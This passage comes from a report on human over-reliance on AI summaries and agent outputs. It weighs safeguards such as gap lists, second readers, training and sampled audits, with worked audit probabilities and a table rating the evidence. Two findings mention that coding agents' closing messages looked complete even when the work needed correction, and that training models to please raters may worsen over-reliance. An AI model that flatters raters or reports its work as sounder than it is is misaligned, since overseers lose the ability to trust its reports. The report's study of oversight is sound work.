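People given summaries broken into segments accepted an average of 1.06 false statements in the test that followed, compared with 0.58 for those given continuous text. Profeti and Pinzauti suggest that segments make it harder to cross-check facts and remember where they came from. With about a dozen people per version, this is very weak evidence against bullet points, but it is one of the few results here from AI summaries with the full text available.

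### Summaries that state their gaps

An institution could require every summary to list what it leaves out. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested something similar in their earlier round, which compared three ways of presenting an agent's work. Participants caught 65% of wrong answers with a list of requirements and assumptions, 52% with a cited summary and 39% with a flowchart of the agent's steps. One participant preferred the list because it showed what the agent could not find.

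Each design was tested on different tasks, so the errors in the list may just have been easier to find. The list also took the most time, about nine minutes on wrong answers, compared with seven for the flowchart and five for the cited summary.

An AI system can't list a gap it hasn't detected, such as an age limit that a subagent left out of its notes. A form with fixed fields, like Cochrane's summary tables, would help more, because the writing agent would have to look for the required figures or leave a visible blank.

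### A second reader

Adding a second reader may not reduce over-reliance. Skitka tested a similar safeguard in a flight simulation, with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew and the other helped to watch for problems while doing multiplication sums. The pairs made as many errors as the students who worked alone.

People may check a report less carefully when they share the task. Suppose a careful official finds 60% of flaws. Two such officials checking independently would find 1 − 0.4², or 84%. But if each relies on the other and finds only 30%, together they would find 1 − 0.7², or 51%, which is less than one careful official would find alone and takes two people's time.

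A second reader is more likely to add something if she doesn't see the summary or her colleague's decision first. She could start with the trial and write down whom it covers, and the authority could then compare her note with the summary on page 1. This second review would be too expensive for desk lamps but not for implants.

Training was one of the few things that helped in the same experiment. Students who learned about the two errors of automation bias followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify every instruction did not significantly help. Neither kind of training reduced the number of events they missed when the aid gave no prompt, so training may do little for a reader whose summary omits a warning. General training in AI also hadn't prevented the doctors in Pakistan from following wrong diagnoses.

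### Sampled audits

An authority that can't afford a second reader for every report can check a random sample. If 5% of summaries are flawed and a check finds 60% of flaws, each audited case has a 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 chance of exposing one. The chance that an audit of 30 cases finds at least one is

1 − 0.97^30 ≈ 0.60

The authority therefore has a 40% chance of finding no flawed summaries, even though one in twenty is flawed. A clean result doesn't prove much, because with the same quality of checking, a tool that got 16% of its summaries wrong would still pass an audit of 30 about one time in twenty.

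| Share of flaws the auditor finds | Chance of finding at least one in 30 cases | In 100 cases | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 79% | 99% | 59 |
| 60% | 60% | 95% | 99 |
| 10% | 14% | 39% | 598 |

*Assumes that 5% of summaries are flawed*

The quality of the checking matters as much as the number of cases. An auditor who compares page 1 only with page 34 may be in the bottom row, because both pages can lack the same fact. Checking thirty cases against the sources at half an hour each takes 15 hours, which is manageable for an office that handles thousands of reports.

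The authority should choose the cases at random, perhaps with extra cases from the decisions where an error would do the most harm. It can't rely on thin summaries as a sign of trouble, because Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that coding agents' closing messages were hardly any sparser when the work later needed correcting.

An audit measures the tool but doesn't show whether officials catch its errors. To test this, the authority could occasionally plant a flawed summary and step in before anyone acts on it. Airports run a similar test by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real luggage. Planted errors would also make flaws more common, which may keep readers looking for them longer. The officials would need to know about the practice, and some might start to assume that every oddity is a test.

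### The evidence for each condition

The strength ratings in this table are rough judgments based on how large the experiments were, how consistent their results were and how directly they measured over-reliance.

| Condition | Effect on over-reliance | Strength of evidence | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience with the material | Reduces it, but experts remain vulnerable | Moderate | Mainly AI advice on medical images |
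| Accountability | Reduces it in students, unclear in professionals | Mixed | Older automation |
| Rare errors, steady reliability | Increase it | Moderate | Visual search and older automation |
| Heavy workload, little time | Increase it | Moderate | Older automation and other AI advice |
| Easier checking | Reduces it in mazes, unclear for agents' answers | Moderate for mazes, weak for text | Other AI advice; only usability tested on AI summaries |
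| Source links | May reassure readers who don't open them and help those who do | Mixed | Chatbot answers |
| Having to think first | Reduces it, but users dislike it | Moderate | Other AI advice |
| Expressed uncertainty | Reduces it | Moderate | AI search answers |
| Long explanations | Raise confidence without raising accuracy | Moderate | Language-model answers |
| Training models to please raters | May increase it | Weak and disputed | Language-model answers |
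| Summary read before the details | Gives the summary more influence | Moderate | AI summaries |
| Summary broken into segments | May increase it | Weak | AI summaries |
| List of requirements and assumptions | May reduce it | Weak | Agents' answers |
| Second reader | No reduction found | Weak | Older automation |
| Training about automation bias | Fewer wrong instructions followed, no fewer events missed | Weak | Older automation |
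| Sampled audits | Can reveal flaws, effect on readers unknown | Calculation only | Neither |
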